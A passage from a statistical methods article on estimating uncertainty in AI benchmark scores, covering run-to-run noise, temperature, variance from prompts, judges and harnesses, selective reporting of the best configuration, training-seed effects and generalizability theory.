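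The benefit of extra runs depends on the ratio of W to B. Unlimited runs would reduce the variance from B + W to B, a factor of 1 + W/B, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. The ceiling is 3 in Miller's example, so extra runs could shorten the item-level error bar by up to 42%. Zhou and colleagues found a median ceiling of 1.34 on the LeetCode problems, where models usually passed a given problem on every run or failed it on every run. Unlimited runs would shorten the median model's error bar by 14% and the most variable model's by 23%.

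Those models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and the ceiling can be much higher elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 on MuSR, a set of 756 multi-step reasoning questions. For Ministral 8B, a small open model that scored about 50%, the item-level standard error was 1.82 points with one answer per question and 0.91 with 50. Halving the standard error means dividing the variance by four. (Reruns can also help more when comparing two models on the same items, because much of the between-item variance then cancels.)

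The best balance between more runs and more items depends on their relative cost. Suppose writing and checking a new item costs as much as c model answers. With N items and K runs, the total cost is N(c + K) and the variance is (B + W/K)/N. Their product is smallest when K = √(cW/B). If new items are free, it is best to use as many as possible and ask each one once. On the LeetCode benchmark, W/B is about 0.28, so five runs would be best if a new problem cost as much as about 88 answers. In Miller's example, W/B is 2, so five runs would already be best if a new item cost as much as 12.5 answers.

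The exact number of runs matters little. If the best number were really 16, using five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat a benchmark like theirs is to estimate B and W, which is impossible with one run. Two or three runs give a reasonable estimate.

### Two estimates of run noise

The obvious way to measure run noise is to use the spread of the K run scores. In the invented ten-item table, this gave a run-level standard error of 0.041.

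The alternative is to measure the variance within each item and average it over the items. For a right-or-wrong item with mean x̄, the variance of its K answers is x̄(1 − x̄) × K/(K − 1). Items 5 to 8 in the table each had one answer in four that differed from the rest, so each has a variance of 0.75 × 0.25 × 4/3 = 0.25. The answers to the other six items never changed, so their variance is zero. The average over the ten items is W = 0.10, and the run-level standard error is √(0.10/40) = 0.050.

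The same calculation gives B = 0.158, which is the variance of the item means (0.183) minus the part due to run noise (W/K = 0.025).

Both methods estimate the same run-level standard error, but the pooled one is far more reliable because it uses the variation within every item, while the other uses only the K run scores. If run scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from five of them can easily be from 0.35 to 1.67 times the true value.

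Wang compared the two estimates in a simulation with 100 items and five runs, in which the model had a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. Over 10,000 repetitions, the variance estimate from the five run scores was about 500 times more variable than the pooled estimate. This example especially favors pooling because variance estimates are unusually stable when the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With Miller's even spread of difficulty, the ratio would still be about 140, and pooling needs no extra data.

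The pooled method requires random variation in the answer to one item to be independent of random variation in the answers to the others. This is normally true when the software draws each answer separately. It isn't true when a model is retrained with a new random seed, because retraining can change its answers to many items together. Wang excludes that case.

### Treating every answer as independent

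The shortcut formula gives neither the item-level nor the run-level standard error when applied to all NK answers from N items and K runs. For Miller's 100 items and ten runs, √(p(1 − p)/(NK)) is 1.6 points, while the correct item-level standard error is 3.2 and the run-level one is 1.3.

The formula assumes that the evaluator asked 1,000 different questions. Ten answers to the same question form a cluster, so the design effect applies, with K answers per cluster and ρ = B/(B + W). Here ρ is 1/3 and the design effect is 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4, so the standard error should be twice what the formula gives. If used to estimate run noise, the formula gives too large a value because it counts stable differences in question difficulty as noise.

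For the typical model in the LeetCode study, with five runs and a ρ of 0.74, both errors are about twofold.

The remedy is to average the scores of each item's answers, then apply the item-level formula to the N means. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, does this with three attempts per task.

### Lowering the temperature

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness in the answers, unless the aim is to study the model at that lower temperature.

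His first example is a true-or-false test on which the model answers with a single token. At temperature 1, its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%. W falls from 1/6 to 0, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays at 1/4. With 100 items and one run, the item-level standard error is 5.0 points at either temperature. More runs could reduce it toward 2.9 points at temperature 1, but they can't reduce it at temperature 0, because each item gets the same result on every run and all the variance is between items.

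Wang found a similar trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do. He measured the noise in score differences between pairs of models. Most of it came from the models' varying answers at a temperature of 0.8, and from the choice of questions at 0.2. The total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Lowering the temperature can also change the score. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer range evenly from 1/3 to 1, with an average of 67%. Rounding each chance to 0 or 1 raises the average to 75%. Real scores can move in either direction. Zhang and colleagues compared greedy decoding with the average of 50 sampled answers per question for Llama 3.1 8B. The greedy score was 4.2 points lower on MuSR but 3.4 points higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

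Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the simpler harness at its recommended temperature of 1.0, and 20.4% at zero. The standard deviation between runs was 1.0 point at both settings, so lowering the temperature reduced the score by 11 points without making it any steadier. For another model, Devstral-2, the two scores were almost identical.

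Fixing the random seed is less harmful, because it doesn't favor any particular kind of answer. But it only repeats the same random draw, so the score is no closer to the model's true average.

For multiple-choice questions that a model answers with one token, the evaluator can do better by recording the probability that the model assigns to the correct choice, which is pᵢ itself. This removes W without changing the model's behavior, and in the evenly spread example it reduces the variance by two thirds. Models that reason at length before answering need repeated runs instead, because the probability of the final choice depends on the reasoning before it.

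### Measured spreads between runs

Recent evaluations show that the spread across runs varies greatly with the size of the benchmark. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on six Arabic-language models, gives results from three runs of each model on each benchmark, with only the random seed changed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Singh and Vempati (2026), in *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, ran each of ten models five times on 28 particle-physics software tasks. The item-level standard errors in the table come from the shortcut formula, using one run and either a typical score for the benchmark or, for HEPToolBench, an assumed score of 50%.

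| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between runs (points) | Item-level standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPToolBench, tasks passed | 28 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| AA-LCR-Ar, long documents | 100 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| AraDiCE-Culture | 180 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 0.7 to 1.8 | about 2 |
| ArabicMMLU, general knowledge | about 14,000 | 0.2 or less | 0.3 |

Run noise should shrink with the square root of the number of questions, and it roughly does. ArabicMMLU has about 140 times as many questions as AA-LCR-Ar, so its spread should be about 12 times smaller, or 0.26 points. The match is rough because W also differs between benchmarks.

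The Jais 3 figures are averages over several models, which helps because three runs provide very little information about any one model. On AA-LCR-Ar, the standard deviations for individual models ranged from 2.1 to 4.2 points, and differences that large between them could easily be due to chance.

Individual results can change between runs even when the overall score varies little. HEPToolBench awards partial credit as well as a pass or fail, and the average partial-credit score had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points between runs. The number of tasks passed was less stable, with a standard deviation of 0.94 tasks out of 28, because one wrong field can turn a pass into a fail. The outcome was the same in all five runs for 82.5% of model-task combinations.

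Single runs can be misleading on larger benchmarks too. Across the 12 setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. They warn that a reported improvement of two or three points may just be the result of a lucky run.

### More variation than independent answers would produce

The formulas for run noise assume that each item has a fixed chance of success and that repeated answers are independent. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than these assumptions imply (overdispersion), especially for agents.

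The analysis starts from the Rasch model from educational testing, which calculates the chance of success from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The basic version treats repeated attempts as independent, each with exactly that chance of success. A beta-binomial version, which lets the chance vary around the calculated value, fitted the results much better on AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a test of tool use. Standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty, although the ranking of the agents barely changed. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find real security flaws, reports a similar improvement in fit.

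This doesn't necessarily mean that the run-level formula is wrong. If an agent is unusually good at certain tasks for its overall ability, its attempts at those tasks will agree with each other more than the Rasch model predicts, even when the attempts are independent. The formulas for B and W allow for this because they use each item's own results instead of calculating the chance of success from ability and difficulty.

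The run-level standard error would be too small if the chances changed between sessions, for example because a provider updated its servers. Runs from one session would then resemble each other more than runs from different weeks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their data. They submitted all five runs of each model and prompt as a single batch job, so they could not have detected changes from day to day.

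A change in conditions can also shift many items in the same direction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. If resources fluctuate from run to run without anyone recording it, each run's score moves up or down as a whole. With a shared shift of variance D, the formula becomes:

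- run-level standard error = √(W/(NK) + D/K)

Adding items does not reduce the second term. If W = 1/6 and the shared shift has a standard deviation of 2 points, the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 500 items and 2.1 points with 5,000. Without the shared shift, these would be 1.8 and 0.6 points.

The pooled estimate leaves out D entirely, because it is calculated only from variation within items, on the assumption that this variation averages out across them. The spread of whole-run scores includes D, so it is worth calculating both, preferably from runs on different days. If the run scores are much more spread out than the pooled estimate predicts, the items are probably shifting together, though with only a few runs the difference has to be large to be convincing.

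HEPToolBench's published figures allow a rough check of whether tasks vary independently between runs. On average, 4.9 of a model's 28 tasks changed outcome at least once in five runs. A task with one odd result out of five has a variance of 0.2, and a task with a two-to-three split has a variance of 0.3. If the tasks varied independently, the number of passes should have a standard deviation of about 1.0 to 1.2. The observed standard deviation averaged 0.94, so there is no sign of a shared shift. But all ten models ran on a single workstation with fixed settings, where such shifts are less likely than on a commercial provider's servers.

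## The standard error across prompts, judges and other settings

Run noise mostly averages out over many items, but a change of prompt, judge, harness, training seed or computing resources can shift scores on many items in the same direction. A stricter judge, for example, marks down borderline answers throughout the benchmark, whether it has 100 items or 10,000.

Suppose an evaluator picks one configuration at random and runs it once on a fixed set of N items. The variance of the score is:

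- S + (I + W)/N

S is the variance of the shifts, which are the differences in average effect between configurations. I is the interaction variance, which comes from effects that differ between items, such as a wording that helps on one question and hurts on another. W is the run noise from the previous section. Adding items reduces the contributions of I and W but not that of S.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured similar components on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn chat questions that a judge marks from 1 to 10. Five models answered the questions, and the same five acted as judges. For the answers of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the variance between judges was 0.95, and all the other sources, including differences between questions, added up to 3.28. Averaging over the 80 questions reduces the 3.28 to 0.04 but does not reduce the 0.95. A score from one randomly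 chosen judge therefore has a standard deviation of 0.99 points, which would fall only to 0.98 with 800 questions.

For the same reason, a small percentage of variance can be misleading. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes only 8.7% of the variance in individual scores to the choice of judge. But in an average over 500 answers scored by one judge, the choice of judge would contribute about 50 times as much variance as the ordinary variation between answers.

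### Calculating it from whole-benchmark scores

The evaluator runs all the items under each of C configurations, which gives C scores. If s is their standard deviation, then:

- configuration-level standard error = s/√C

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measures how often models comply with the 400 requests for harmful content in HarmBench. Zhang collected one response per request from each of six models, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same responses with 12 different prompts, all containing the same definition of harm. The table shows the results for two of the models. The item-level figures come from the right-or-wrong formula.

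| | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest harmful rate | 13.3% and 37.5% | 3.2% and 5.2% |
| Mean of the 12 rates | 26.2% | 4.5% |
| Standard deviation of the 12 rates | 8.8 points | 0.7 points |
| Configuration-level standard error of the mean | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Item-level standard error with one prompt | about 2.2 points | about 1.0 point |

If an evaluator used only one of these prompts on DeepSeek V3, the score would have a standard error of 8.8 points from the choice of prompt, four times the item-level standard error. For GPT-4.1, the choice of prompt mattered less than the choice of items. So no single allowance for prompt wording would suit every model, even with the same benchmark and judge.

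Most of the shift came from the 100 copyright requests. Averaged over the six models, the harmful rate in that category varied by 39.6 points between prompts, and no other category varied by more than 5.4. Zhang suggests that whether a paraphrase of protected text is harmful is often debatable. A large shift therefore need not affect every item, and a bigger benchmark with the same share of copyright requests would shift just as much.

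The spread of the C scores already contains the interaction and the run noise, so adding a run-level term would count that noise twice. The spread doesn't include the effect of drawing new items, because every configuration used the same ones.

### Which configurations belong in the average

The formula treats the configurations as exchangeable, meaning any of them could stand in for any other. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a test to apply before looking at the results. If people normally name a setting when they quote the score, as in "two-shot accuracy", each version of that setting should have its own score. If they don't name it, and the versions are exchangeable, the evaluator can average over them. When in doubt, Li and Ni keep the versions separate, because doing so at worst makes real differences harder to detect, while wrongly averaging can hide them.

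Li and Ni applied this test to 15 small open models and 2,365 science questions from ARC-Easy. Their 32 configurations combined four wordings of the instructions, four orders of the answer options, and either no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) or two (two-shot). They averaged over the wordings and orders but reported zero-shot and two-shot results separately. Each answer was the option the model gave the highest probability, so reruns would have been identical and the run-level standard error was zero.

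Llama-3.2-3B averaged 88.5% zero-shot and 67.7% two-shot. An average over all 32 configurations would be 78.1%, which is 10.4 points from each. It would also hide that Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 points behind Llama-3.2-3B without examples but 16.6 points ahead with them. Two-shot accuracy also depended on how the examples were presented. When they were part of the question, they lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by between 10 and 51 points, depending on the wording. Its two-shot accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the examples were presented as earlier turns in the conversation and the options were in their original order.

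Individual questions were less stable than the overall scores. With one configuration, the reliability of a question's measured difficulty was at most 0.65 for every model, so at least 35% of the variance came from the configuration. Much of this variance averages out over 2,365 questions, as the formula for I predicts, but some remains. Li and Ni split the wordings and orders into two halves and compared each model with itself across the halves. A test that averaged over zero-shot and two-shot, and accounted only for the choice of questions, found one half better than the other in 18.7% of the splits. Requiring the same half to be better in both settings reduced this to 3.6%.

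The configurations must also measure the same skill. Messing requires alternative prompts to keep the same task or rubric, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, four prompts gave scores between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt-related terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth prompt didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it changed the answer format.

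Harnesses can differ in this way too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on this set of interactive puzzles with a standard harness that lets it keep notes, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The formula would give a mean of 81.3% with a standard error of 18.6 points, but these figures wouldn't be useful. ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to "answer different evaluation questions" and publishes the results separately.

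Finally, the configurations should be a random sample from a set that the evaluator can describe. This is feasible for prompts. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of prompts with the same meaning by listing alternative instructions, orders of the answer options, option labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and separators between options. A computer can then draw combinations at random. It is much harder to list all the judges or harnesses that a competent team might use.

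The draws should also be independent. Zhang's 12 prompts are three versions of each of four designs, and the third version produced a higher rate for DeepSeek V3 in every design. The three versions averaged 24.3%, 18.6% and 35.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If the versions are three clusters of related wordings, the standard error is 8.8/√3 = 5.1 points instead of 2.5.

### Intervals from a few configurations

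Evaluators rarely test many configurations, and a standard deviation calculated from three scores is very imprecise. If the three happen to be close together, the error bar will be far too short. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. This method assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

| Configurations | Correct 95% multiplier | Margin, in standard deviations | Coverage with 1.96 instead |
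|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.24 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 | 92% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 0.37 | 94% |

Going from three configurations to five halves the margin of error, because the multiplier falls and √C rises. After about ten configurations, nearly all the improvement comes from √C.

Five judges gave Qwen MT-Bench scores of 8.02, 8.39, 6.09, 7.16 and 5.99. The scores have a mean of 7.13 and a standard deviation of 1.09, so the standard error is 1.09/√5 = 0.49. Multiplying by 2.78 gives a 95% interval from about 5.8 to 8.5, a large part of the ten-point scale. For DeepSeek V3 on HarmBench, 12 prompts would give an interval from 20.7% to 31.8% if they were independent, but from 4% to 48% if they formed three clusters.

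### Hand-picked configurations

An interval for Qwen's score with any reasonable judge is valid only if the five judges are a random sample of reasonable judges, but Zhu and colleagues chose them by hand, as nearly everyone does. The spread will be too small if a team picks several similar prompts and too large if it looks for awkward cases. Dividing the spread by √C makes the problem worse, because it implies that adding more hand-picked prompts would bring the average ever closer to the true value for all prompts.

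In this situation, the range is easier to defend. "Between 6.0 and 8.4 with these five judges" is true however the evaluator chose the judges. Zhang also suggests reporting the range across several prompts. Evaluators should report the number of configurations with the range, because ranges grow as more are added. For scores that follow a bell curve, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations with three configurations, 2.3 with five and 3.3 with 12. Untested configurations may also score outside the range.

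Another option is to define the correct score as the average over the chosen set, as Zhu and colleagues do with their five judges. The finite-population correction then applies, and the judge term becomes zero if every judge takes part equally. Having all five judges mark every answer is expensive, so they rotate the judges, and each marks a fifth of the answers.

They tested this by repeatedly drawing results from the full data, with five judge calls per question. The top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time when one judge marked everything, and 20% of the time when the same number of calls was rotated among the judges. The rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

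### Judges and prompts in practice

Messing studied judges on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four models as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from instructions affecting the judges differently. The wording of the instructions on its own contributed less than 0.5%. About 94% of the ratings were "safe", so the disagreement concerned a small number of borderline responses.

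The 43.8% is a rough figure because it comes from only three judges. If judges follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation between them could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Messing checked that no single judge was responsible for the large share of variance from the three judge-related terms, which was 73% with the full panel and between 68% and 83% after dropping any one judge.

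Wording mattered little on AILuminate but a great deal on HarmBench, and results from other studies are just as hard to generalise. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) replaced a judge's detailed scoring form with a one-sentence instruction, which reduced the judge's agreement with the reference labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Changing the judge's temperature made a difference of at most 0.6 points. But the effect of the format changed in size with a different judge and a different model's answers, and on hard queries it also changed direction. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, the interaction between judge and prompting strategy explained 5.6% of the variance in scores, while the strategy alone explained only 1.2%. Testing several prompts with one judge would therefore show little about how they work with another.

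*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares harnesses across many agent benchmarks. Its statistical model, fitted to results from eight models and four harnesses, estimates a gap of about 9 points between the best and worst harnesses. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times as large. This suggests that the choice of harness is less likely to distort comparisons between very different models, but the calculation assumes that a harness helps every model equally. The choice can matter far more for one model on one benchmark, as GPT-6 Astra's 37-point difference shows.

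Messing found that coverage falls as benchmarks grow, and the same happens in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three judge models each scored 4,676 matches with five prompts, and the target was the average over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single combination had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but only 78% with 2,000.

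A small shift is enough to cause this. If each match counts as a win or a loss, the item-level standard error with 2,000 matches is about 1.1 points. A standard deviation of 1.4 points between configurations would then reduce coverage to 78%. With 100 matches, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the same shift would leave coverage at 94%. Coverage for Messing's wider intervals stayed at or above 95%. Those intervals were too wide for this target because they also included variation from new judges and prompts.

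### How many prompts to sample

Lior and colleagues offer a practical way to choose C when a computer can generate the prompts. They want the average over the sampled prompts to be within one percentage point of the average over all possible prompts, with at most a 10% risk of missing by more. They apply the same limits to the variance. The procedure is:

1. Choose a reference model and run the benchmark with 100 randomly drawn prompts. Treat the results as the truth.
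2. For each possible number of prompts n, draw many subsets of n from the 100 and record how far each subset's average is from the full average.
3. Find the value that 95% of these differences stay below.
4. Choose the smallest n for which this value is at most one point, and use that many random prompts for every model.

The 95% in the third step is stricter than the stated 10% risk requires. It also makes the procedure for the average easy to approximate by hand, because 95% of differences should be below 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of scores between prompts and n is the number of prompts. Keeping this limit below 1 point takes four prompts if s is 1 point and 35 if s is 3 points.

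The procedure would give about 26 in the second case, because the subsets come from the same 100 prompts that define the truth, so a subset of all 100 would have no error. The number it gives is therefore too low whenever it is a sizeable fraction of 100. A larger reference run would reduce this bias.

Lior and colleagues found that the number of prompts required depends on both the benchmark and the model, so the number estimated on a reference model may be wrong for another. On all three benchmarks they tried, the small Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many prompts as Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests using a small model as the reference to save compute. The results on one of the three, the factual quiz SimpleQA, combine variation from prompts with variation from questions, because each new prompt came with a new random selection of 1,000 questions from about 4,000. The change in questions alone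 could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points.

### Publishing the best of many

Variation between configurations also lets developers choose a flattering result. With Zhang's 12 prompts, the developer of DeepSeek V3 could report a harmful rate of 13.3% when the average was 26.2%. The usual item-level margin around 13.3% would be about 3.3 points, so readers couldn't tell from it that the result had been selected.

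If results differ only by luck and follow a bell curve, the best of five exceeds the mean by 1.2 standard deviations on average, the best of 12 by 1.6 and the best of 27 by 2.0. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. The site allowed some companies to test many variants and publish only the best score.

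The paper gives inconsistent simulation results for the benefit, about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 for ten in another. Messing later estimated how much a developer could gain from 27 variants through measurement noise alone. The table shows his estimates in Elo points, the site's rating scale. The first column of figures uses the matches in his sample, a median of 163 per model. The second is a projection to 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the public leaderboard.

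| Scoring method | Gain in the sample | Gain with 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge model, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| Average over three judge models and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

With human voting, collecting more votes removes most of the gain from choosing among variants. More votes don't help as much when all the scores come from one judge and prompt, because the developer can still benefit from the quirks of that judge and prompt. In reality, some of Meta's variants were presumably better than others, so part of any gain from choosing among them would have been real. An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing the configuration before seeing any results, or by publishing the score from every configuration tried.

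### Training seeds

Training a model involves random choices, such as the initial values of its parameters and often the order of the data. A random seed determines these choices, so training with a new seed produces a different model. This variation matters for claims about a training method, because the same method might have produced a better or worse model, but not for evaluations of one released model, which is a fixed factor.

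Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for the initial parameters. They tested 21 checkpoints of each on 13 benchmarks, including MMLU in two formats. Their main table lists the standard deviation between seeds next to the 95% margin for the choice of items, and they conclude that the seed variation is generally smaller. But a fair comparison requires dividing the margin by 1.96 to get the standard error. The table here does this for eight of their 14 rows. All values except the number of items are in percentage points.

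| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation between seeds | Published 95% margin | Item-level standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 0.55 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| MMLU, standard format | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 0.53 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
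| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 4.23 |

The seed variation is larger than the item-level standard error in the first five rows and smaller in the other nine rows of the full table. If a new seed changed the result on each item independently, the variance between seeds would be W/N (see the previous section), which can't exceed the item-level variance, (B + W)/N. So on the first five benchmarks, a new seed probably shifts many items together. The evidence is weak for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, where the difference is small.

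On standard MMLU, the models scored 25.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guesses may favor one answer letter, and the seed could determine which one, so changing the seed could change thousands of answers at once. Variation across seeds was less than half as large on the same questions in the cloze format, where the model chooses between the texts of the answers instead of their letters.

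Seeds don't always cause shared shifts. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 expected from independent errors. The quarter of networks that scored highest on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. After just four passes, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected from independent errors. So a new seed acted like a rerun for fully trained classifiers but like a new configuration for undertrained ones.

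Wang later tested whether pairs of language models that differed only in training seed had significantly different scores. If seeds made no difference, about 5% of pairs should differ at the 5% level. There were more significant differences than expected by chance on Natural Questions and fewer on HellaSwag, which fits the results of Madaan and colleagues. Wang recommends checking which pattern a benchmark shows before using seed variation as the standard for judging a result.

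Recent studies have also found large seed effects in smaller training projects. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly between seeds, even with the data in the same order, though HellaSwag scores were again fairly stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested the resulting models on the same 1,000 items with greedy decoding. The margin for the choice of items was 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Until then, the project had compared recipes on the assumption that repeating a recipe would give the same score.

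## How the two standard errors relate and how to combine them

If a claim extends beyond the specific questions and prompt used to produce a score, its error bar has to account for both new items and new configurations. The item-level and configuration-level standard errors can be computed from the same table of results and combined with a little algebra.

### Splitting each result into parts

Suppose an evaluator runs every one of N items once under every one of C configurations, which statisticians call a crossed design. Each cell of the table is then a sum:

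- result = overall mean + item effect + configuration effect + remainder

The item effect is how much easier or harder an item is than average. The configuration effect is how far a configuration moves scores up or down in general. The remainder is run-to-run luck plus any tendency of one prompt to help on one particular item. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) uses the same model for film ratings, with films and raters instead of items and configurations.

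Call the variances of the three effects A, B and E. (The letters change here. A is the between-item variance, which the section on repeated runs called B. B is now the variance between configurations, previously S, and E is I + W.)

An item's mean over the C configurations contains the item's own effect, the average of the C configuration effects, and the average of C remainders. Every item went through the same configurations, so the average configuration effect is the same for every item. It shifts all the item means equally and doesn't affect the variance between them, which is A + E/C.

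An unusually hard set of items lowers all C configuration scores equally, so item difficulty doesn't affect the variance among them. That variance is B + E/N.

Dividing these two variances by N and C gives the squared standard errors. The overall average contains all three kinds of effect, so its variance has all three terms:

| Quantity | Estimates |
|---|---|
| Squared item-level standard error | A/N + E/(NC) |
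| Squared configuration-level standard error | B/C + E/(NC) |
| Full variance of the score | A/N + B/C + E/(NC) |

Adding the two squares counts the remainder twice, so one copy has to come off:

- combined standard error = √(item-level² + configuration-level² − E/(NC))

A reader who has both standard errors but not E can still put bounds on the combined standard error. It is at least the larger of the two and at most the square root of the sum of their squares. For DeepSeek V3 on HarmBench, Zhang's 12 prompts gave a configuration-level standard error of 2.5 points, and the item-level standard error is at most 2.2 points. If the 12 prompts count as independent, the combined standard error is between 2.5 and 3.4 points.

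### A worked example

Let A = 0.15, B = 0.0009 and E = 0.07, with five configurations. These values would suit a benchmark of right-or-wrong items with an average score of about 67%, where changing the configuration typically moves the score by 3 points (the square root of 0.0009). The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Items | Item-level | Configuration-level | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
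| 100 | 4.05 | 1.79 | 4.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 1.35 | 1.40 |

With 100 items, an evaluator who ignored configurations would only slightly understate the standard error, reporting 4.05 instead of 4.27. With 10,000 items, the item-level standard error is less than a third of the combined one, and the configuration-level standard error is nearly as large as the combined one. A/N and B/C are equal when N = AC/B, which is 833 items here.

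Most evaluators use only one configuration, which is worse. With 10,000 items, the item-level standard error would then be 0.47 points, but the combined one would be 3.04 because B is divided by 1. A nominal 95% interval based on the item-level standard error would contain the true value about 24% of the time.

In a simulation, Messing shows that coverage rises as an evaluator varies more settings and includes them in the calculation. He set the variances for prompt, judge and temperature to similar sizes so that each would have a visible effect. With 2,000 items, intervals based on items alone had 5% coverage. Including prompts raised it to about 52%, and including judges as well raised it to about 84%. Only intervals that also included temperature reached the nominal 95%.

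### Estimating the parts from a table of results

A cell's remainder is its value minus its row mean and its column mean, plus the overall mean. Suppose the four columns in the invented table of ten items and four runs were four prompts instead. The answer to item 5 in the first column was wrong, so that cell is 0. The item's mean is 0.75, the column's mean is 0.50 and the overall mean is 0.60, so the remainder is 0 − 0.75 − 0.50 + 0.60 = −0.65.

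The squares of all 40 remainders add up to 2.8. Dividing by (N − 1)(C − 1) = 27 gives E = 0.104. The other two variances follow by subtraction, a method that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, derives from the classical analysis of variance:

- A = variance of item means − E/C = 0.183 − 0.026 = 0.157
- B = variance of configuration scores − E/N = 0.0067 − 0.0104 = −0.0037

A true variance can't be negative, but the estimate of B came out below zero because the four column scores happened to be closer together than the remainders alone would make them on average. This is common when the true B is small. The formula then gives a combined standard error of 0.132, which makes no sense because it is less than the item-level 0.135. The convention is to set the estimate to zero, which makes the combined standard error equal to the item-level one. Messing advises evaluators to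 report such zero estimates openly. With four configurations, a zero estimate is weak evidence that the prompt doesn't matter.

With one answer per cell, an evaluator cannot separate the two components of E, I and W. As the Stanford chapter explains, a model that is unusually good at one item looks the same as a model that guessed the answer by luck. The combined standard error is still correct, because both components are divided by NC. But the evaluator needs to separate them to know how much more runs would help, since K runs per cell reduce E only from I + W to I + W/K.

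Each repeated run must also generate a new response. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked each judge model to rate the same answer three times, and at first 99.8% of the repeats were byte-identical because the service relaying the requests had cached the first response and was returning copies. Anand would have estimated run noise as zero without logging an identifier for every response.

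### Generalizability theory

Educational testers worked this out long before language models existed. An essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner, and classical test theory combines everything except the pupil into a single error term. Generalizability theory separates these sources of error, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) describes. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is now the standard reference.

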